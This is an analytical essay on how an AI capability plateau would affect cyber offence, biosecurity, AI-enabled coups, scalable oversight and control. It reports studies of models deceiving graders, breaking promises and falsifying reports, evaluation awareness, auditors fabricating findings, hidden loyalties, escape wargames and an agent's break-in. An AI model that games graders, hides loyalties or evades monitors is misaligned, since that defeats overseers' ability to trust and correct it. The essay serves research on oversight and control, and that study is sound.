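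*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. These figures compare only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly keep much stronger systems internal, so the full gap is larger.

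The leading companies are closer to one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found the top four within 25 points in a chess-style rating based on people's votes. Under the usual chess formula, a 25-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 54 percent of the time. But voters may not notice differences that matter in difficult research.

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow from the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 141,000 by early 2028. The 7 percent figure implies that Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of more than a million.

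Huawei's main constraint is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Chinese developers also use some foreign chips, so their shortage is less severe than Huawei's.

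If AI stopped improving now, Chinese developers might match the best public models within a year but still be unable to run nearly as many copies. That would put them at a disadvantage in war or research, where the number of copies matters. A criminal needs far fewer copies, so falling prices matter more for misuse than for catch-up.

### A $100,000 capability for $600

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and about $600 in two:

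$100,000 ÷ 13² ≈ $592

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK's designers built it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

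The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK. But if a search like this cost $600, a hobbyist could afford one.

The job may not get that cheap so quickly, because prices fall at different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests. After two years, the $100,000 job would cost about $170 at the fastest of these rates and $9,600 at the slowest.

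A cheap model that matches an expensive one on short questions may still fail at a long search. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A low price per step doesn't help an attacker when the attack needs every step and the model can't complete them all.

Some results also need expensive human checking. Anthropic confirmed the HAWK attack by running it, but its researchers spent several hundred hours checking a companion result on a weakened version of the AES cipher. At $100 an hour, 300 hours of checking would cost $30,000, no matter how cheap the model was. Criminals can often avoid this cost because they can test a break-in by trying it.

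How fast the price falls also depends on why AI plateaued. The 13-fold figure comes from a period when both software and chips were improving rapidly. If AI stalled because researchers had stopped finding better algorithms, the price would fall more slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If only chips kept improving, and at that rate, the $100,000 job would still cost $50,000 after two years and about $3,000 after ten.

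These prices matter little once someone has found an attack and published the code, because everyone else can then use it without paying for the search.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software flaws are the clearest test of whether cheap AI helps attackers or defenders more, because both sides search for the same flaws. Defenders have had some successes. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

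Few organisations can work at that speed. According to Anthropic, AI now finds so many bugs that the people who sort, verify and fix them struggle to keep up. If AI doubles the number of known flaws and attackers keep exploiting the same share, they will exploit about twice as many.

Fixing a flaw can help attackers, because the change to the code shows them where to look. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them without help. It also used 21 patches to the core of Windows to build eight attacks that took full control of the computer. Epoch AI then reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do similar work, turning fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

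Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. The company held back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security firms early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is very little time to fix the flaws that such a model can find. Once the weights are released, a developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and AISI warns that people can often remove the remaining safeguards.

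### When attackers' tools stop improving

A plateau should help defenders of maintained software. A model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program. Suppose it can find 1,000, and the maintainers fix half of the remaining flaws each year. After five years, about 31 are left. If a stronger model exposed another 1,000 every year, the backlog would never fall below 1,000. Maintainers can also run the same model on new code before releasing it, which lets them search for flaws before attackers can.

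The plateau has a drawback for defenders, though. During rapid progress, the companies with the best models can use them to protect everyone against attackers with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues note that this advantage disappears near a ceiling, where attackers' models are about as good as defenders'. The outcome then depends more on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Large companies would still have far more chips, so they could search more code than a criminal group could.

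Software that nobody updates would become steadily more dangerous, because its flaws would remain while becoming cheaper to find. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that AI can find and repair flaws in time, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a similar worry, that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. It also reports, in favour of open models, that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agent.

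The first year or two of a plateau would probably be the worst for software security, because followers would gain the leader's hacking ability before most of the backlog was fixed. After that, well-maintained systems should become safer than they are now if developers keep paying for the work. Old medical devices and factory controllers might need replacing.

### Biology is harder to patch

Biological defence gains much less than software defence from a pause in attackers' progress. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices in a day, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to take it. Finding a weakness in the human immune system also does not remove it, so studying possible attacks does not reduce their number.

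Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. In their example, even an excellent AI model for predicting protein structures might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Some biological models also need little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, so limiting access to large data centres would not stop people from training similar models.

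Withholding a dangerous model delays misuse, but the access effect lets more actors train an equivalent as costs fall. In the image-recognition example, training cost fell 200-fold over four years. If the cost of training a $1 billion model fell at the same rate, someone could reproduce it for $5 million four years later. That might be too expensive for a lone terrorist but not for a wealthy sect or a small state.

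Attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, even as AI advice gets cheaper. A long plateau would give governments time to screen orders for dangerous DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve the air in public buildings. These measures would be useful whichever pathogen an attacker chose. If governments instead treated the plateau as a reason to relax, the risk would grow each year as more people gained access to the same capability.

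### A decisive lead without an explosion

Catch-up should make it harder for any one company or country to dominate the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. He assumed that many projects compete and that AI changes the world like the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

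Kokotajlo argues from military history that a short lead could be decisive if progress speeds up. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a great power in the industrial era could have conquered the others if it had been 30 years ahead. If events move 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months should be. A company could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's public research. Faster research would not by itself speed up spying, and the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

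In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his original argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has secrets that its rivals would need three years to rediscover. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the rivals need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would have to collect ten times as many secrets, which is very hard if most of its progress comes from open research.

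The review compares two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. A plateau is like both cars braking, and the distance shrinks again, as the leader's advantage did in the table above. A lead of a few months would then be far from decisive unless the leader had already used it to gain territory, weapons or control of a government, which can outlast the technical advantage.

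If AI stopped improving but still made other technology advance ten times faster, three years could again bring thirty years' worth of progress, which is close to the world Kokotajlo described. Today's followers are less than three years behind in AI models, but a shortage of chips could leave them increasingly far behind in everything else. If λ is 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole, a country with a hundredth of another's research effort makes discoveries about 32 times more slowly. It could copy many of its rival's inventions, but perhaps not secret weapons. On a plateau, a decisive advantage is therefore more likely to come from having many more chips than from having a better model.

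### Seizing a state from the inside

A small group could take over a powerful country's government instead of defeating the country. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a company doing this through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI had taken control of the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines takeovers led by people, starting from the premise that a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials and that AI could replace them.

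A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. The head of an AI company might direct millions of copies to plan a coup before anyone outside the company knew the system existed. This route to power depends heavily on the growth path. In the table's example, the leader is more than a thousand times ahead after six months but only ten times ahead after a year. If the group had not acted by then, rival companies and governments would have systems good enough to detect its plans and resist them, though the group might still have more chips.

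Another danger is that someone who trains a model could give it a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve all its users while advancing that person's interests. If governments and armed forces adopted the model, it could help that person at a critical moment, and it might pass the loyalty on to models it helped to build. This danger depends more on wide adoption than on a technical lead, so a plateau doesn't remove it. A plateau does give auditors years to examine a fixed set of models, with help from equally capable AI from other suppliers. Buying from several suppliers also makes it less likely that one person's hidden instructions reach the whole army.

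Catch-up does least to reduce the danger of AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow that person's orders, even illegal ones. The leader would need an advantage only over people at home, not over foreign rivals. Citizens and opposition parties might have equally capable models, but they would not have the drones, the police databases or the government's chips. A long plateau would also give an army more time to automate.

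Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI should obey the law rather than any individual, that outsiders should audit models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions should have access to the most powerful capabilities. Sharing access need not increase misuse much, because a parliament, a court and a rival agency can all use a model without anyone publishing its weights. A plateau gives time to set up these safeguards, but the leaders who would have to accept them are often the people they are meant to restrain. A company's best opportunity to seize power probably passes within a year or two after a plateau begins, while a government's may keep improving as long as it keeps replacing people who could refuse an order.

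## Oversight and control when the capability gap stops widening

Auditing a model for hidden loyalties, or checking its work for sabotage, gets harder as the capability gap between the model and its examiner widens. If capabilities plateau, the gap stops widening, but it would still exist and might be large. Whether it is tolerable depends on how well a weaker checker can judge a stronger system.

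### How a weaker checker can judge stronger work

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Most proposed solutions try to make the checker's job easier:

- **Debate:** Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. A judge who could never have found the flaw in an argument may recognise it once the other side points it out.
- **Critique:** One model looks for mistakes in another's work and shows them to the person checking it.
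- **Task decomposition:** The overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, checks those answers and combines them.
- **Weak-to-strong supervision:** A weaker model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on them. The hope is that the stronger model learns what its teacher meant without copying its teacher's mistakes.

These methods help, but not by much so far. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates. Consultancy resembles how most people use AI today, since they ask one model and then decide whether to believe it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises other experiments, in which stronger debaters raised the accuracy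 of AI judges only modestly and weak supervisors brought out only part of a strong model's ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using such methods in production.

### What a 400-point gap means

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and they rated the players with Elo scores, which chess uses to predict results. The overseer's chance of winning is:

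P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

If the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins about 9 percent of contests when it is 400 points behind, and about 1 percent when it is 800 points behind.

For a gap in general ability, those odds assume an even contest. Neither role has a built-in advantage, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Oversight can be more favourable than that. Spotting a lie may be easier than telling a convincing one, which gives the overseer a head start. Extra ability may also be of little use to the opponent. In noughts and crosses, for instance, a genius can't beat a competent child. The table applies the formula to invented advantages of both kinds:

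| Type of contest | Overseer 400 points behind in general ability | 800 behind | 1,200 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Overseer has a 400-point head start | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Opponent gains only a quarter-point of skill per point of ability | 36% | 24% | 15% |
| Both advantages | 85% | 76% | 64% |

Giving the overseer a head start only postpones the problem, because the overseer's chances eventually fall about tenfold for every 400 Elo points the gap grows. If the gap is large, it is more useful to choose forms of oversight in which extra ability doesn't help the opponent much. Computer-checked proofs are an extreme example.

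Engels and colleagues tested four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which player is secretly killing them. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. In the coding game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In the wargame, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens. In debate and the wargame, the opponents' skill barely changed as general ability rose, while the overseers' skill improved. In the coding game, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer, mostly because stronger models were better at writing sabotaged programs that worked, though the sabotage in those programs was no harder to detect.

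From these results, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Coding | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is by far the highest rate but hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The other rates are close to the 9 percent of an even contest. None of these rates is a forecast for real systems, because researchers told the models to misbehave, the sabotage was simpler than real attacks, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The coding estimate also depends on a fitted trend continuing beyond the games played, in which even the strongest saboteurs won only about half the time against the weakest inspectors.

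A 400-point gap is also large compared with the gaps between leading companies. The top four in Stanford HAI's report are only 25 points apart on the kind of rating that Engels and colleagues used for general ability. As rivals catch up during a plateau, a company or government could therefore use another model of almost equal ability to check each leading model. This helps only if at least one of the models is trustworthy, and it leaves people as far behind the models as before.

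### Chains of overseers

A trusted model could instead check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. This works only if every check succeeds. When the contest favours neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 gives the overseer a 24 percent chance at each step and 6 percent overall, compared with 9 percent for a single step. A chain helps if the overseer has a 400-point head start. Across an 800-point gap, a single step then succeeds 9 percent of the time, while four steps of 200 succeed 76 percent of the time each and 33 percent overall. Engels and colleagues found the same general pattern, with one step working best whenever the contest favours the opponent.

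An intelligence explosion keeps producing new generations of AI that must be overseen, and each is another chance to lose control. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this danger by a "control half-life", the time after which the chance that people have kept control falls to one half. If each new generation has a 10 percent chance of permanently escaping its overseers, the half-life is about 6.6 generations. That is about 20 months if a generation takes three months, and about 20 years if it takes three years. On a plateau, companies would still retrain models and replace them with cheaper ones, and each replacement could go wrong. But the capability gap between an overseer and the next system it had to check would be smaller.

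### Narrowing the gap

Better oversight tools can close the gap more easily when the systems they check have stopped improving. Suppose better tools and training raise an overseer's effective score by 100 points a year, starting from 400 points behind. If the other system has plateaued, the overseer's chance of winning a contest that favors neither side rises from 9 percent to 50 percent in four years. If the other system gains 200 points a year, that chance falls to 1 percent in the same time. The oversight work still helps, because without it the chance would fall to 0.1 percent. But researchers would have trouble measuring their progress, because a stronger system would replace each one by the time they had tested a method against it.

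There is some evidence that overseers can improve without becoming more generally capable. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that AI overseers' failures on one kind of check had no clear link to their ability, and that giving them an explicit procedure removed 61 percent of the shortfall. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. Its audits then scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the much stronger Opus 4.6, and it rarely flagged a harmless model.

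Training the auditor took several attempts. When Rosu and Wang rewarded it for worrying findings, it learned to fabricate them. They then tried rewarding it for correctly identifying planted behaviours, but it learned to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including harmless models in the training. A plateau would give researchers time for such trial and error. Auditors still need much improvement. Rosu and Wang cite a benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

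Companies have a commercial reason to do some of this work. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, an essay on AI safety research, predicts that if AI progress is slow, many alignment problems will appear first in weaker systems and industry will work on them, using obvious methods such as simple forms of debate and AI-assisted checking. This has partly come true, since leading developers now use AI to audit models before release. The essay argues that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that companies won't solve by default. If capabilities plateau, those would probably be failures that customers never notice.

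### What else time buys

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of OpenAI's early strategy, argues that a year of safety research is worth more once very powerful systems exist, because researchers can experiment on them. One commenter guesses it is worth ten times as much. A plateau would give researchers years to run such experiments.

Test results would stay useful for longer. Apollo Research tests models for deception, but *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says these tests are now its second priority because "they cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". If no more capable generation follows, the results still apply. Researchers would also have time to run many more tests. If a model passes every one of a large number of independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about three divided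 by the number of trials. At 10,000 realistic trials a month with no failures, that limit would fall to one in 10,000 after three months and one in 200,000 after five years. But a rate of one in 200,000 could still mean 5,000 failures in a billion tasks, and companies might run far more than a billion.

A fixed model also lets researchers compare methods fairly. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could try their own auditing techniques on it. With a shared test case, researchers can tell whether a new technique is better or the model was just easier to audit.

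Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may gain even more from a plateau. A detailed map of one model takes a long time to make and could lose much of its value when the company replaces the model. The work may be easier than researchers had assumed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire examined the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90 percent of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. The most optimistic reading is that this could be most of what interpretability needs, which Africa calls highly speculative. Knowing what each neuron does also falls far short of knowing the whole model's goals. Still, a company that used the same model for ten years could keep adding to its map if it did not retrain the model too heavily.

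People could also learn more from accidents on a plateau, because the lessons would apply to systems still in use. OpenAI took ten days to confirm its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, and fully investigating such an incident, writing new rules and making repairs could take a year or more. In an explosion, several new generations of systems might arrive in that time.

### Work that nobody can check

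Another commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* doubts that people could assess an AI's ability once it is smarter than they are. This is a serious problem for a high plateau. Engels and colleagues could calculate success rates because they knew who the Mafia player was and which programs contained a flaw. Rosu and Wang knew which behaviours they had planted. If nobody can understand an AI's plan for an economy or a new training method, nobody can say whether the overseer was right to approve it. Researchers then can't measure the overseer's success rate or tell whether a new oversight method has improved it.

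Researchers can partly work around this by planting flaws and checking whether the overseer finds them. But the planted flaws would have to come from people or trusted models, and a superhuman system might invent flaws that are harder to find. An overseer that caught every planted flaw could still miss the system's.

People who can't judge a plan by reading it can sometimes judge it by its results, such as whether an investment strategy made money or a bridge stayed up. After ten years on a plateau, people would have a long record of one system's advice and its results, whereas in an explosion the system would be obsolete before most of the results came in. The record would be least useful for decisions that people can't reverse, such as giving an AI command of an army. It would also be little help in detecting a system that gave good advice only until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

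Even if people can understand each piece of an AI workforce's output, there may be too much for them to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that its authors know of no research on how people could oversee the huge volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Suppose people can read 1 percent of an AI workforce's output today. If running costs fall fourfold a year and companies spend the savings on more AI work, the same reviewers would read about one piece in 100,000 after five years. AI reviewers would get cheaper at the same rate, so they could keep up, but people would then depend on them almost completely.

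### Models that behave well for the grader

All this testing could mislead people if models behave well only because they expect to be graded. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader scores highly and do that. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell by watching a model which one it has learned.

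Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks about its grader. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training:

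| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. It might therefore have looked safer in an ordinary honesty test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, describes a similar effect in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

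A model that aims to please its grader may work honestly for as long as it expects cheating to be caught. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees a way to fake its test results, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. More testing during a capability plateau would produce a longer record of good behaviour from such a model, but would not reveal what it would do if it thought nobody was checking.

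Two lines of research help explain how training could produce such models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a toy example that a trait can spread without earning any reward because it tends to occur alongside behaviour that does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. If this is right, developers can't get rid of grader-pleasing just by adding more kinds of training task. The habit might even keep growing during a plateau, as companies continue to train models whose abilities have stopped improving.

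The evidence is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or o3 may be unusual. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined an earlier claim that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. It traced much of the evidence to serious bugs, and the only experiment it corrected and reran did not support the claim.

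However, models seem to be getting better at noticing tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of Olmo that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test, and earlier work found that such awareness makes models look safer than they are. Models may therefore learn to please graders, and developers need to measure this in each model, but training does not inevitably cause it.

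A plateau would give researchers time to improve these measurements and try other training methods, but they still could not directly test the most important case, in which an AI could successfully go rogue. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls such situations "dangerous inputs". Developers cannot safely put an untrusted model in one to see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from situations where an attempt to go rogue would fail. A capable model may be able to tell the difference. Interpretability might eventually get round this problem by showing why a model behaves well.

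### When the best model fails its tests

Companies already have models they do not trust enough to release. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

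The tests evidently catch some problems, at least in models that do not hide them well. While AI is improving, a company that shelves a model can hope that the next one will be better and safer. If progress plateaus, the shelved model might be the company's best for years, so the company would be under great pressure to retrain it until it passed the tests.

If a company keeps retraining a model until it passes a set of safety tests, some version will almost always pass, whether or not it is safe. Suppose each round of retraining has a 20 percent chance of fixing the model, a fixed model always passes, and a flawed one passes 10 percent of the time. After ten attempts there is a 96 percent chance that at least one version has passed, but 29 percent of the versions that pass are flawed. If flawed models can recognise the tests and pass half the time, two-thirds of the passing versions are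 flawed. A second set of tests that the company never used during retraining would help, unless the model could recognise those too.

Keeping a model internal does not make it safe either, as Anthropic has said. Axios reported that staff were debating whether to use future frontier models only internally. An internal model may have access to the company's code, its chips and the training of later models, and fewer outsiders would see its mistakes. During a plateau, a company might use such a model for years, and its staff could come to trust it only because nothing had gone wrong yet.

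### The running cost of control

If people can't tell whether a model has good aims, they can fall back on control. If capabilities explode, control only has to work for a few months, on systems near human level, while people or AI find a more lasting solution. It will probably fail once the systems are far more capable than whatever is restraining them. If capabilities plateau, the systems do not outgrow control in the same way, but it may have to work for decades.

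Small annual risks add up over a long plateau. If control has a 1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the total risk is about 10 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty. If people learn from near misses and halve the annual risk every year, the total never reaches 2 percent. Such a plateau is therefore much safer if control keeps improving than if companies set it up once and leave it alone.

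Control also costs money and slows work down. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) treats oversight as a scarce resource, and points out that an organisation using someone else's model may have a good monitoring system but lack access to the records it needs. A company might accept a 20 percent increase in running costs during a six-month crisis, but over twenty years it would be competing with companies that had decided not to pay. Cheaper computing would reduce the bill for each task, but a rival that skipped the precautions would keep the same percentage advantage.

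Nobody has shown that control is good enough to rely on for so long. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that developers are applying control techniques to AI agents, but that nobody has demonstrated a full safety case, meaning a structured argument that the techniques make a powerful, possibly hostile system safe to use. On a plateau, people would have time to build one and test its assumptions. They would also be tempted to cut the budget for control after several years without an incident, even though a hostile system waiting for a better opportunity would cause no incidents either.

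## How much alignment is enough, and when to hand decisions to AI

People would not need to control AI for decades if they could align it well enough to trust it. A plateau could make alignment easier, because methods that work on the strongest existing systems would not also have to work on far stronger ones.

### Safe up to what level?

In a series of essays on the alignment problem, Carlsmith separates several standards that people often confuse. The most demanding are:

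- **Safety at all scales:** Developers can safely build even the most powerful AI that is possible.
- **Fully competitive safety:** They can do this while keeping up with extremely reckless rivals.
- **Permanent safety:** People never lose control of AI, however far into the future.

Carlsmith's own standard is lower. He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits from them, and have not lost control to AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. The agents must be vastly better than human experts at almost everything, but they can be the weakest systems that meet this requirement. People could then ask them how to build stronger systems safely. If the agents tried their hardest and found no way, people working alone would not have found one either.

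A reliable ceiling on capability brings these standards closer together. If no AI can pass a certain level, methods that are safe up to that level are safe at all scales. Reckless rivals could still save money by skipping precautions, but they could not build anything above that level. Permanent safety would remain difficult because companies would keep retraining their models and giving them new work.

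If AI capabilities plateaued below superintelligence and the weaker systems did not take over, people would have avoided the alignment problem instead of solving it. They might not lose much by going without superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that fast AI only slightly better than people could be almost as useful where experiments and construction are the main bottlenecks.

A plateau in capabilities would not make alignment provable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use is unlikely, although some restricted systems may be easier to check. A model that never changes can still be used in situations nobody has tested. Restricting the tasks it is used for may therefore help certification more than limiting its intelligence.

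The lower standard becomes dangerous if the plateau is temporary. Methods that worked for years could fail on the first stronger system, and people might trust them too much because of their long record. Society would also depend on AI more than it did when the plateau began. A safety assessment should therefore state the highest level of capability it covers, and developers should need new evidence before they train anything above that level.

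### Restraint without an agreement

Carlsmith compares two quantities for each developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and the safety range is the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its safety range, and three "security factors" help:

- **Safety progress** extends the safety range.
- **Risk evaluation** shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are.
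- **Capability restraint** stops the frontier from passing that edge.

In one analogy, explorers are in a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. They need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-discipline to stand still until the way is clear.

A technical plateau automatically provides much of the needed restraint, even for developers who would never have agreed to stop. But if AI stalls after its capabilities have already passed what developers can handle safely, companies would have to withdraw some systems or limit what those systems may do while safety research catches up.

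A plateau also provides less restraint than it seems to. Carlsmith's measure of power includes what people allow an AI to do as well as what it can do. Suppose a company lets the same model run its payroll, then its computer security, then its purchases of chips. By this measure, the AI has gained power even though the model hasn't improved. Restraint on a plateau therefore depends mainly on how people use AI, which is harder for outsiders to monitor than a giant training run.

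### Using AI to align AI

Many plans for safety progress rely on AI to do alignment research. *AI for AI safety*, another of Carlsmith's essays, describes a race between two feedback loops. The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people use AI they can safely work with to improve all three security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

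The safety loop is at a disadvantage during an explosion because AI may become good at raising benchmark scores well before it is good at alignment research, and every new generation brings new problems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny treat the extra work as a tax, measured as the effort needed to keep AI trustworthy and competent at safety work relative to the effort spent on making it more capable.

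Suppose a company needs three months of research to reach a certain capability and another three to make the system safe, an alignment tax of 100 percent. A rival that starts two months later and ignores safety reaches the same capability a month before the careful company finishes. In an explosion, the rival could use that month to move further ahead. If capability plateaus at that level, the careful company has equally capable AI a month later.

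A ceiling also limits the total tax. Greenblatt and Stastny count it only until a software explosion fizzles out or AI becomes capable enough to stabilise the situation. They guess that once people have handed decisions over to suitable AI, it has a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. Most of the difficulty is therefore in making the first handoff safe, and a plateau doesn't remove that difficulty.

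If a shortage of chips caused the plateau, it would slow safety research too, though probably by less. Greenblatt and Stastny expect extra thinking, as opposed to extra computing power, to help safety work more than capability research. But safety teams would have to compete for chips with paying customers and research on cutting costs, so companies might need to reserve a share for them. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also by Carlsmith, lists practical resource limits among the obstacles.

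### What automated researchers can already do

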